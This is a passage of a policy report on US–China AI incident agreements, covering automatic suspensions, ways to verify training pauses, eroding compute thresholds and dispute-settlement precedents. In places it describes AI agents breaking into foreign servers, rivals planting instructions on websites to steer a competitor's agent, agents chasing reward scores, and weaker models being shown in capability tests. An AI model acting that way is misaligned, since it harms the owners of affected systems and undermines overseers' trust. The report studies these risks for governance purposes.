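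False alarms are the most common objection, and they matter much more for heavy measures than for light ones. Suppose again that one alert in 20 is real. Stopping a single job for an hour after every alert means losing 20 job-hours for each real incident, while pausing all frontier training for 11 days means losing 220 days. Only small measures can sensibly be automatic, and larger ones need some confirmation first.

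Sabotage is harder to answer. Finke warns that someone who wants a restriction to continue could stage incidents. A rival could also plant instructions on a website that lead a competitor's agent to break into something, so that the competitor has to stop training. Limiting automatic measures to the system involved and to a few days reduces what a saboteur can gain. Heavier measures should require that the developer's logs match the victim's and that investigators have looked for planted instructions. A pause in both countries would remove a rival state's advantage, but it would also reward a saboteur who wants to stop AI development altogether.

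Automatic halts also make hiding an incident more attractive. To counter this, the agreement could apply them to concealed incidents too, and halve the suspension for a developer that reported on time.

A draft for the United States and China could look like this. The periods are starting points, set with OpenAI's two pauses in mind.

| Measure | When it starts | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
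| Preserve records and share technical data | With the first notification | Automatic | When both sides close the case |
| Cut the system off from the other country's computers | Within an hour of notification | Automatic | When the developer shows that it has fixed the fault |
| Help the victim | On request | The victim's government | When the victim's government no longer needs help |
| Suspend the model or type of job involved | Within 24 hours of the two sides' logs matching | The developer's government | After 14 days, or on passing the agreed tests |
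| Pause that class of training at the developer | After technical staff from both countries find that the fault is general | The developer's government | After 30 days, with one renewal if the fault remains |
| Pause that class of training in both countries | When other developers probably share the fault | Both leaders | After 30 days, unless both renew it |

The decision on a joint pause stays with the leaders because it requires the greatest sacrifice and because each side would need a way to verify that the other had stopped. Companies could start with a smaller version. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back its own most capable models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up sooner. This would not need a treaty, but a company could break such a commitment without consequences.

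The American government would also need the power to carry out any suspension it promises. Unless Congress passes a law, it could promise to suspend a model only if the developer had already agreed to allow this, perhaps through an addition to the September accord. The tests for ending a suspension could come from the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027, but the Chinese government would want Chinese engineers to help write them.

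## Verifying limits on AI development

From outside a company, a pause in training looks much like ordinary work. When Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. The delay probably did happen, since Anthropic also mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival government would want better evidence before stopping work in its own laboratories.

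Two studies describe ways to get better evidence. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, surveyed dozens of verification mechanisms and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. They describe the estimates as quick and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume that governments want these mechanisms as much as the US government wanted security after the attacks of September 2001. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and arranged verification mechanisms in six layers, each meant to back up the others.

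A complete shutdown is the simplest limit to verify, because chips that draw no power can't train anything. But it would also cut off every customer, so governments would accept only a pause that lets companies keep running the models they already sell. Verifiers would then have to distinguish this permitted use from forbidden training on the same chips, which is difficult because both use the same basic arithmetic.

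### Counting chips and finding data centres

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their data centres. Existing chips would be harder to track, because millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024 and nobody kept a central record. Each country would have to declare where its chips are. Inspectors would then visit, check that a random sample of the declared chips is present, and install cameras to show whether any are removed.

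A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip is on the wrong continent, but not which building it is in. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 could protect a key from a determined state.

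Neither method finds chips that a country never declared. Satellites can spot a large new building with heavy cooling and its own power supply, but they can't easily tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and the world has tens of thousands of data centres. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, and they would rely on tracking the chips for smaller sites. They also suggest tracking the few hundred to few thousand specialists on whom frontier AI and chipmaking depend, because their absence from their usual work would be noticeable.

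### Watching power and networks

Chips draw different amounts of power and exchange different amounts of data when training a model than when serving its users. A state could blur this difference at modest cost to disguise training. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that inspectors read the code once, confirm that the chips are running an approved model, and record the pattern of power and traffic as a baseline. Inspectors would then monitor only those measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

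Another option is to prevent large training runs by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a group of about 128 can answer text questions with little outside communication. A group with fast internal links and only a slow link to the outside can serve customers but can't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and networking equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best choices if governments need verification soon. However, it would interfere with image and video services, and researchers keep finding better ways to train over slow links.

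Slow links are also aimed at pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The joint pause proposed in the previous section instead covers a type of reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. Power use and network traffic during this training probably look a lot like they do when a model is serving customers.

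Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept the data passing between chips and check it for discrepancies with the work the developer declared. Sensors such as power meters would also estimate a site's total computing, to check that the declared jobs add up to it. Both could be fitted to existing data centres, but the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment around the chips. The proposal also still needs a way to analyse the data without giving one side the other's models.

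### Re-running samples of declared work

A developer could log every job its chips run, in enough detail for someone else to repeat part of the job. Inspectors could then pick some jobs at random, rerun short segments in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the log. If the reruns confirm enough of the log, the developer can argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

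Sampling is a poor way to find one hidden incident, as the section on checking reports explained, but a large training run fills many entries in the log. Suppose the log lists *N* jobs, of which *F* are false, and the checkers re-run *n*. The chance that their sample contains exactly *k* false jobs is

*P*(*k*) = C(*F*, *k*) × C(*N* − *F*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*) to the power *F*.

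Suppose a country logs 10,000 jobs of 10^23 operations each, or 10^27 in total. To hide a forbidden run, it has to falsely describe every job the run uses. Suppose also that re-running a falsely described job always exposes the mismatch. A single mismatch might be a clerical error, so an agreement could require three before one side makes a formal complaint.

| Size of the hidden run | False jobs in the log | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least three |
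|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1,000 | 29 | 61 |
| 10^25 operations | 100 | 294 | 615 |
| 10^24 operations | 10 | 2,588 | About 5,070 |

Checkers need to re-run only a small part of the log to detect a run of 10^26 operations. The sample grows about ninefold with each tenfold reduction in the size of run they need to detect, and for a run of 10^24 they would have to re-run a quarter of the log to find a single false entry. Requiring three mismatches instead of one roughly doubles the work. The sample of 294 in the middle row is meant to catch one false job, and it would find three or more only 57% of the time.

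A re-run may not always expose a false job. Scher and Thiergart explain that developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so chips may carry out 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a run that needs only 10^25. Because an honest log can include that many extra operations, a developer could hide other work in the margin. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool a re-run, and that somebody still has to build the trusted data centre. The data centre would have to be very secure, because developers would send their code and weights there.

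Companies have begun to publish rough accounts of how they use their compute. Anthropic calculated that it used 6% of its AI research compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). To verify a figure like that, a foreign inspector would need the list of computing jobs behind it.

### Security features on the chips

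If AI chips kept a trustworthy record of their work, verifiers would not have to infer it from power use or network traffic. Some chips already have a secure area that incident investigators could use. On Nvidia's H100, which is widely used for AI, this area can also sign a statement of what it ran. As of 2024, the feature worked on only one chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

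Scher and Thiergart prefer to start with a separate secure processor, housed beside the AI chip in a box that disables the chip if opened. The processor could log what the chip does, restrict which other chips it talks to, or stop it when a licence expires. They estimated that developing a simple version would take one to two years, and that making enough of them and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. Building the same functions into the AI chips would take longer, because replacing the old chips would take more than a year.

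This approach offers the closest view of what chips are doing, and in principle it reveals nothing to the other side except whether the work was allowed. But it is hard to decide who should make the hardware, because Beijing and Washington would each suspect a secret weakness in a processor from the other's country. A device that can report on chips can also switch them off, which would give whoever controls it power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

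### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programmes require no new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees for their safety, and that people who report violations be offered asylum. These methods can reveal almost any kind of violation, including those that measurements would miss, such as a plan to restart training early. Baker and colleagues worry that governments could abuse better lie detectors, if anyone develops them. They also worry that nobody knows how well interviews work against people trained to lie.

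Large projects should be hard to hide from their own staff, but this safeguard may be weakening as AI agents take over more of the work. Infobae reports Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work. When an agent takes over an engineer's task, one fewer person can tell an inspector about it. Inspectors will increasingly need the agents' records as well as interviews with staff.

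### How the layers cover one another

The table compares the mechanisms. Any times it gives are 2024 estimates by Scher and Thiergart. They are counted from a decision to go ahead, so they do not show what exists today.

| Mechanism | What it can detect | What it misses | Time needed | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with inspections | Declared chips that have gone missing | Chips nobody declared | Under 1 year | Number and location of chips |
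| Timed signals to chips | Chips far from their declared place | Chips without the feature, or with a stolen key | 2–4 years | Rough location |
| Satellite images | Large new sites | Small sites, and what a site is for | Under 1 year | Nothing the host has to hand over |
| Power and traffic patterns | Departures from approved work | Careful disguise | Under 2 years | Code, for a short time |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Nothing, but it blocks large training runs | Small runs and training suited to slow links | Under 1 year | Layout of the data centre |
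| Network taps | Work that differs from the log | Sites without taps | Needs research | Almost everything, unless the analysis stays confidential |
| Re-running samples | False entries in the log | Work left out of the log | 1–5 years | Code and weights, to the trusted data centre |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Most forbidden work on that chip | Chips without one | 2–5 years | Very little, if the design is sound |
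| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything a willing witness knows | Small or loyal teams | Under 1 year | Whatever staff know |
| Inspectors inside companies | Forbidden projects in company records | Projects elsewhere | No new technology | Almost everything |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on security features on chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In its full form, each layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own, and the layers fail for different reasons. A secret weakness in the chips would defeat their security features, but not a network tap that both sides had vetted. Loyal staff could keep quiet in interviews, but their silence would not change the readings from power sensors. If a country moved work to a site with no monitoring devices, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might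 still find it.

The design is persuasive as a goal, but most of its technical half is missing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed now would therefore rely on the three layers that depend on people, which are less independent than they look. If each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they were independent, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. But a small, loyal and well-guarded team would defeat all three for the same reason, so the combined chance would be closer to 40%.

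### Auditors instead of new hardware

In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't need the missing technology to verify limits on AI development. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies in each other's countries. The inspectors would have physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, with AI tools to help them search. Most AI companies already record much of what their employees do on screen, so Choussat and Khoja think inspection would mostly mean giving inspectors accounts on existing systems.

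Such inspectors could check limits that power meters could not. They could see whether agents were doing research without human direction, how long agents worked alone, and which skills a company's reinforcement learning was meant to improve. These checks would cover the type of pause needed after an AI incident. To rule out hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would require chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records. These would be compared with the chips that visible projects declare, and satellite images and electricity use would be examined as a further check. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for more than two decades.

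Outsiders have had access of this kind on a small scale. Anthropic gave METR internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). So even invited auditors, if they have good access, can discover things that a company's own reports leave out. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law placing independent assessors inside companies with the same access as employees (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

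### Secrecy, armies and hidden projects

The METR audit also shows that companies will resist disclosure. Anthropic redacted the report so heavily that METR could not publish its more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Having withheld these details from the public, Anthropic would be very unlikely to show them to a Chinese inspector.

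Choussat and Khoja answer that rivals can get these secrets anyway, because staff change jobs, companies publish research, and spies can bribe employees or break into networks. This is partly true, but a spy gets fragments and has to guess what matters, while a resident inspector could read the whole programme in order and ask the engineers to explain it. When the pause ended, both countries would restart with the better of the two sets of methods, and the country that had been ahead would have lost its lead.

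One way to reduce the loss, which Scher and Thiergart mention, is to use inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. An agreement could also give the inspectors a fixed list of questions, such as whether any job of the paused type ran that day, and let them report only yes, no or "access refused". A mixed team with a third-country chair, as suggested for incident inquiries, would help too. None of this would satisfy a company that thinks a single insight could be worth billions, so a government would need the legal power to require inspections.

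Limits on military projects are harder to verify. Whole-lab inspection covers companies, but neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors read a military laboratory's records. Governments probably won't sign an agreement that includes their armed forces, but exempting the military would let a government move forbidden work to it. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make civilian data centres easier to inspect but leave military ones closed to inspectors.

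The best available method is to limit how many chips may go unmonitored. If both sides know roughly how many chips exist, they can agree to set that limit below the number a forbidden training run would need. This works only while such a run needs a lot of chips.

### The erosion of compute thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, notes that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and proposals for an international cap have often used the same kind of limit.

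McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that recent gains came largely from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* also reports his view that the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, used alone, had left the Hugging Face hack outside regulation. Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10^25 since June. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors, because it thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

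A lower threshold makes verification much harder. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, about as fast as an H100, completes about 2.3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days if it averages 30% of that speed. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 43,000 chips, which is close to the size at which Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work. A run of 10^25 needs about 4,300 chips and, by their rule of thumb of a thousand chips per megawatt, little more than 4 megawatts of power. Thousands of ordinary data centres each use that much. In the example above, the lower threshold also increases the sample of logged jobs from 29 to 294.

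The threshold would also have to keep falling. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep limiting that capability.

| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model from the year of signing | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 14,000 |
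| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 180 |

Under these assumptions, by the end of the five-year cap that Finke proposed, a country could defeat the cap's purpose with fewer than 200 chips. Faster chips would reduce that number further. No registry could detect so few chips among the millions in the world.

In the forum thread, backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that monitors could see every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, so a pause could not last as long.

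Vladimir Nesov, who writes regularly about training compute, disagreed in part. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones probably used more than 10^26 operations. The important figure is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 cut it to about a third, so matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take around 10^26 operations. If that is right, compute limits still restrain the most capable models for now, though the table shows that this will not last long.

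### Measuring capability instead

If the number of training operations no longer tracks capability, negotiators could limit capability directly. OpenAI has proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers this much better than compute alone, because a large part of recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

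In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data but not the limit on loss. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve what the model can do without changing its loss. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its later o3 a worse 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. Agents fixated on a task were behind several of the 2026 incidents, so an incident agreement should be especially careful not to create that incentive.

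Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors on site. In a capability test, a developer could present a weaker model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a fix in which a secure area on the chip calculates a hash of the model during the test and again in normal use, so that inspectors can see whether the two match. They considered the problem solved in principle for simple tests, but did not consider the method secure against a determined state on 2024 hardware. Matching hashes would also not show whether the model had performed as well as it could in the test, and it is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it cannot.

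### A 30-day pause and a five-year cap

These weaknesses matter far less for a short pause than for a long cap. A country could not build a secret data centre during a 30-day pause. It could use an existing one, but it would gain only a month of work and risk the whole arrangement. For the joint pause after an incident, each side therefore mainly needs to know that the other's known laboratories have stopped the relevant type of training.

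Inspectors with read access to a system like OpenAI's Control Room could see whether the paused jobs had restarted, without seeing the weights. A company could still relabel a job, so the inspectors would also need to examine a random sample of running jobs and interview some staff. The two governments would have to choose and vet the inspectors, agree on the list of laboratories and test the access before any incident, because 30 days is too short to arrange all this. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That rule is essential here, because a company could otherwise delay inspections for the whole pause by disputing the inspectors' visas.

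A cap that lasts years would also need a threshold that falls on a schedule and tests of capability. Both countries would have to count their chips, including those held by their militaries. Secure processors would take years to develop and install, so governments that might want such a cap by 2030 would have to start paying for that work now. The chip registry should come first because it is the cheapest part and because every chip sold without a record adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.

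## Settling disputes: consultation, fact-finding and arbitration

Verification gives two governments evidence, but they can still disagree about what it shows. In the Shandong case, Washington might deny that the intruder was an American system. Or it might accept that the agents were American but refuse to pay for the repairs. A month later, Beijing might suspect that the developer had restarted the suspended model under another name. An agreement needs a way to handle each of these disputes, but the lists the two governments published in September include none.

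Besides consultation, neutral fact-finding and binding arbitration, states can go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, or to a council their treaty created.

| Step | What it needs | Who can block it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A government willing to answer | The government that receives the question | Hours or days, if the text sets a deadline |
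| Fact-finding | Evidence from both countries, and investigators whom both trust | Whoever holds the evidence | Weeks at best |
| Arbitration | Both states' consent, given before or after the incident | Either state, unless it has already consented | Nearly six years in the best-known border case |
| Court | Both states' acceptance of the court's jurisdiction | Either state, unless it has already accepted | Usually years |
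| Council | A voting rule that allows a decision against a member | Any member with a veto | As fast as its members agree |

The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally. Neither could bring a case against the other at the court over an AI incident unless a treaty or special agreement allowed it. Nobody can force a great power to obey a ruling, so a dispute procedure works only if the losing state would rather comply than lose the underlying agreement.

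### Smoke from a Canadian smelter

In the 1920s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was sending sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, about seven miles away. The two governments began with fact-finding by the International Joint Commission, a standing body they had created under a 1909 treaty. The commission reported in February 1931. According to the United Nations reprint of its report, it recommended compensation for damaged property, but none for people who said they had lost trade.

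Canada wanted to adopt the report, but the United States objected that its definition of damage left out occasional harm caused by unusual weather. In a convention of April 1935, whose text is in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case*, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The two governments asked a tribunal to decide four remaining questions: whether the smelter had caused damage since then and what it was worth, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, what controls it should adopt, and whether those decisions required any further payment.

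Each government chose one member of the tribunal, and a Belgian lawyer chaired it. If the governments had failed to agree on a chair within nine months, an official of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague would have chosen one. Two scientists assisted the tribunal, and its investigators could enter any property where someone claimed damage.

In 1938 the tribunal ruled on past damage but said it lacked the data to settle the other questions permanently. The governments gave it more time, and the two scientists experimented with the smelter's operations until 1940, tracking the gas with balloons, aircraft and recorders in both countries. In March 1941 the tribunal ordered the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington and imposed a permanent system of controls. It held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that injures another by fumes, if the consequences are serious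 and there is "clear and convincing" evidence of the injury.

The arbitration worked largely because Canada had accepted responsibility before the tribunal met, and both governments had promised to carry out its decisions. The smelter also kept emitting the same gas during the six years between the convention and the final decision, whereas an AI developer would have released several generations of models in that time.

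Some of the design would still be useful for AI. A panel on the Shandong case, assisted by an engineer from each country, could answer narrow questions, such as whether agents from a certain training run entered certain servers. Its investigators would need access in both countries, as the smelter tribunal's did. The default method for choosing a chair is especially valuable, because otherwise a government could stop the case by rejecting every candidate.

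### Debris from a Soviet satellite

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the north and west of the country. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet government had given no warning. Canadian officials asked about the reactor that same day but did not receive notes that helped answer their questions until March and May, according to the statement of claim reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

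Canada relied on a 1972 convention that makes a state that launches a satellite absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove carelessness. It also argued that the satellite's intrusion violated Canadian sovereignty, whether or not it caused damage.

The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million, and Canada claimed C$6.04 million of it. *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada left out the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Canada made its formal claim in March 1979, but talks began only about a year later. After three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without expressly admitting liability.

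This settlement was easier to reach because nobody disputed where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it, and Soviet representatives acknowledged the satellite as theirs. The convention also provided for a claims commission if talks failed, so the Soviet government could not just wait for Canada to give up. An AI agent may leave no such identifying mark, especially if it works through rented servers in a third country. The satellite also belonged to the Soviet state, whereas private companies run most frontier AI agents, and no comparable convention makes their home states liable.

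The practice of paying without admitting fault would transfer well to AI incidents. A government could accept a bill for cleaning up a server much more easily than a finding that it had broken international law. An incident agreement could require the developer's home state to reimburse the victim's extra costs up to a fixed limit, whoever was at fault, and allow it to recover the money from the developer. The limit would have to be low enough for governments to accept it before they know whose agents will cause the next incident.

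### Yearly reviews between navies

The Soviet and American navies handled their disputes under the Incidents at Sea Agreement without an outside judge. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review due in Moscow on 12 May, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), but the reviews continued.

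The reviews could also change the rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first one led to a 1973 protocol in which each navy promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the original agreement took only two nine-day sessions to negotiate because naval staffs held practical talks away from political attention.

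Yearly reviews would suit the many small AI disputes that nobody would take to a tribunal, such as whether a failed intrusion belonged on the list. The officers at the naval reviews commanded the ships in question, but officials in Washington don't control companies' AI agents, so engineers from the developers would have to attend to answer the other side's questions. Yearly reviews would also do little for a victim who wants repairs paid for quickly.

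### The MIRI draft

The most detailed dispute procedure written for AI is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their treaty would stop work towards superintelligence, so it is a development limit, but its dispute procedure could be adapted to incidents. Article XI works as follows:

1. A party with a concern notifies the other party and copies in the treaty's technical body and its Executive Council.
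2. The other party acknowledges the message within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the first party can take it to the Council, which shares what it knows. The Council may ask technical staff to collect documents, hold closed sessions or approve a challenge inspection.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" by other states.

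The chemical weapons treaty gives states ten days to clarify a concern. Scher and colleagues cut this to five in their draft agreement because AI moves faster, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope the procedure will be quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone, but the draft sets no deadline for the ruling.

If the Council approved an inspection as soon as the five days ended, and the accused state took the full 24 hours allowed to grant access, inspectors could enter on the sixth day. That would be soon enough to settle whether a company was respecting a 30-day pause. It would be far too slow if agents were still inside a power grid, so disputes about live incidents should go through the incident channel, where deadlines are set in hours.

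Article XII allows a state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty to sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize chips or use military force against the hardware. These protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The state must publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and the Council reviews each action.

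Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way regardless of what a treaty said, and that an explicit rule deters cheating and makes misuse harder. The deterrence argument has some force if, as they believe, superintelligence could kill everyone. But Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre as unprovocative just because Washington had published the right statement. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and many lawyers reject a broad right to strike first.

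An incident agreement should not copy this article, because a government that mistook an accident for an attack could then respond with a real attack. A much narrower right would be enough, allowing each party to block the suspect system from its own networks without permission while the dispute lasted. The other side would agree not to treat the block as hostile.

### Judges with a stake in the case

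The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would at first consist of the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* says the Council acts by unanimous consensus and may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". It could be neutral in a dispute between two other countries. But if either member accused the other of a violation, the Council could make a finding only with the accused country's vote. It would also need both votes to approve a challenge inspection, or to declare that a protective action by either member had gone too far.

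The Council would therefore have no effective power over the two countries whose laboratories matter most. If it reached no finding, each government would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible enough to justify protective action. The draft's safeguard against hasty unilateral action would fail in a dispute between the two strongest parties, where such action would be most dangerous.

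If disputing parties could not vote, a two-member council would have no voters left. A larger council avoids this. An earlier version, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions, including approving inspections, need only a majority, so China would have just one vote in 15 if it were accused. But neither China nor the United States would be likely to sign, since eight other governments could order it to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council on the grounds that the strongest states will join only if the treaty serves their interests.

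Another option is to let a neutral panel's finding stand unless both governments reject it, so that the losing side could not block it alone. Under a similar World Trade Organization rule, a panel's report takes effect unless every member opposes it or a party appeals. The United States halted the organization's appeals body in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges, so a rule like this also needs a way to appoint judges that neither side can obstruct.

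For the United States and China, a workable panel might look like this:

- **Members.** Each government appoints one engineer. The chair comes from a list of six people from third countries, agreed when the two governments sign. If they can't agree on a chair within 24 hours, they draw lots.
- **Questions.** The panel can decide whether a listed incident occurred, which system caused it, and whether a party took the measures it had promised. It does not rule on intent.
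- **Deadlines.** It reports provisionally after ten days and finally after 60.
- **Interim rule.** The automatic measures stay in place while the panel works.

The panel would do fact-finding, but its findings would determine whether the automatic measures had to continue. An administration that has promised to resist global governance might still find this unacceptable, although two governments that choose the panel's members themselves give up much less authority than they would to a UN agency. Arbitration over money could wait for a later round of talks, or begin with clean-up costs below a fixed limit.

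### Whether a state answers for its companies

Under international law, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if it directed or controlled that conduct or later adopted it as its own, but it is not automatically responsible for everything its companies do. Australia could treat the breach of the Medicare portal as an act of the United States if an American agency had ordered OpenAI's agents into it, but nobody has produced evidence of such an order.

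A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent private harm, under what lawyers call the duty of due diligence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not establish that Albania had laid them. The duty depends on what a government knew, or should have known, and on what it could reasonably have done.

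The smelter tribunal discussed how much precaution a neighbour can demand. One of its examples was a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure tried to stop a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia that endangered Soleure's territory. The court first banned the shooting, then allowed it again after improvements that left some risk. The court said Soleure could not demand more precautions near the border than were required inside a canton. By analogy, a government would have to make AI developers protect foreign computers as carefully as domestic ones, but would not have to guarantee that no agent ever escaped.

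The tribunal also cited a case in which the US Supreme Court refused to stop Illinois from polluting the Mississippi, partly because the complaining state, Missouri, was polluting it too. A government that did nothing about its own developers' agents would therefore have a weaker complaint about another country's.

These precedents have limits. The tribunal held Canada responsible for a private company's conduct, but Canada had already accepted responsibility in the convention and did not dispute the general principle. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence over computer networks is a binding duty or only good practice. An incident agreement could settle this between its parties by listing the precautions each must require of its developers, such as monitoring agents during training and keeping their logs.

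### What Australia could claim

Australia had two possible targets after the Medicare breach: OpenAI and the United States.

| Claim | Basis | Best evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal case against OpenAI | Unauthorised access to restricted data | OpenAI's email and public statements | Proving intent or knowledge |
| Civil case against OpenAI | Cost of investigating and repairing the portal | The same, with Services Australia's records | Modest losses and little precedent |
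| Due diligence claim against the US | Failure to supervise a company on its territory | The lack of a federal duty to monitor or report | Minor harm, and no sign that Washington knew |
| Sovereignty claim against the US | Trespass on a government server | Server and developer logs | The agent was not the American government's |

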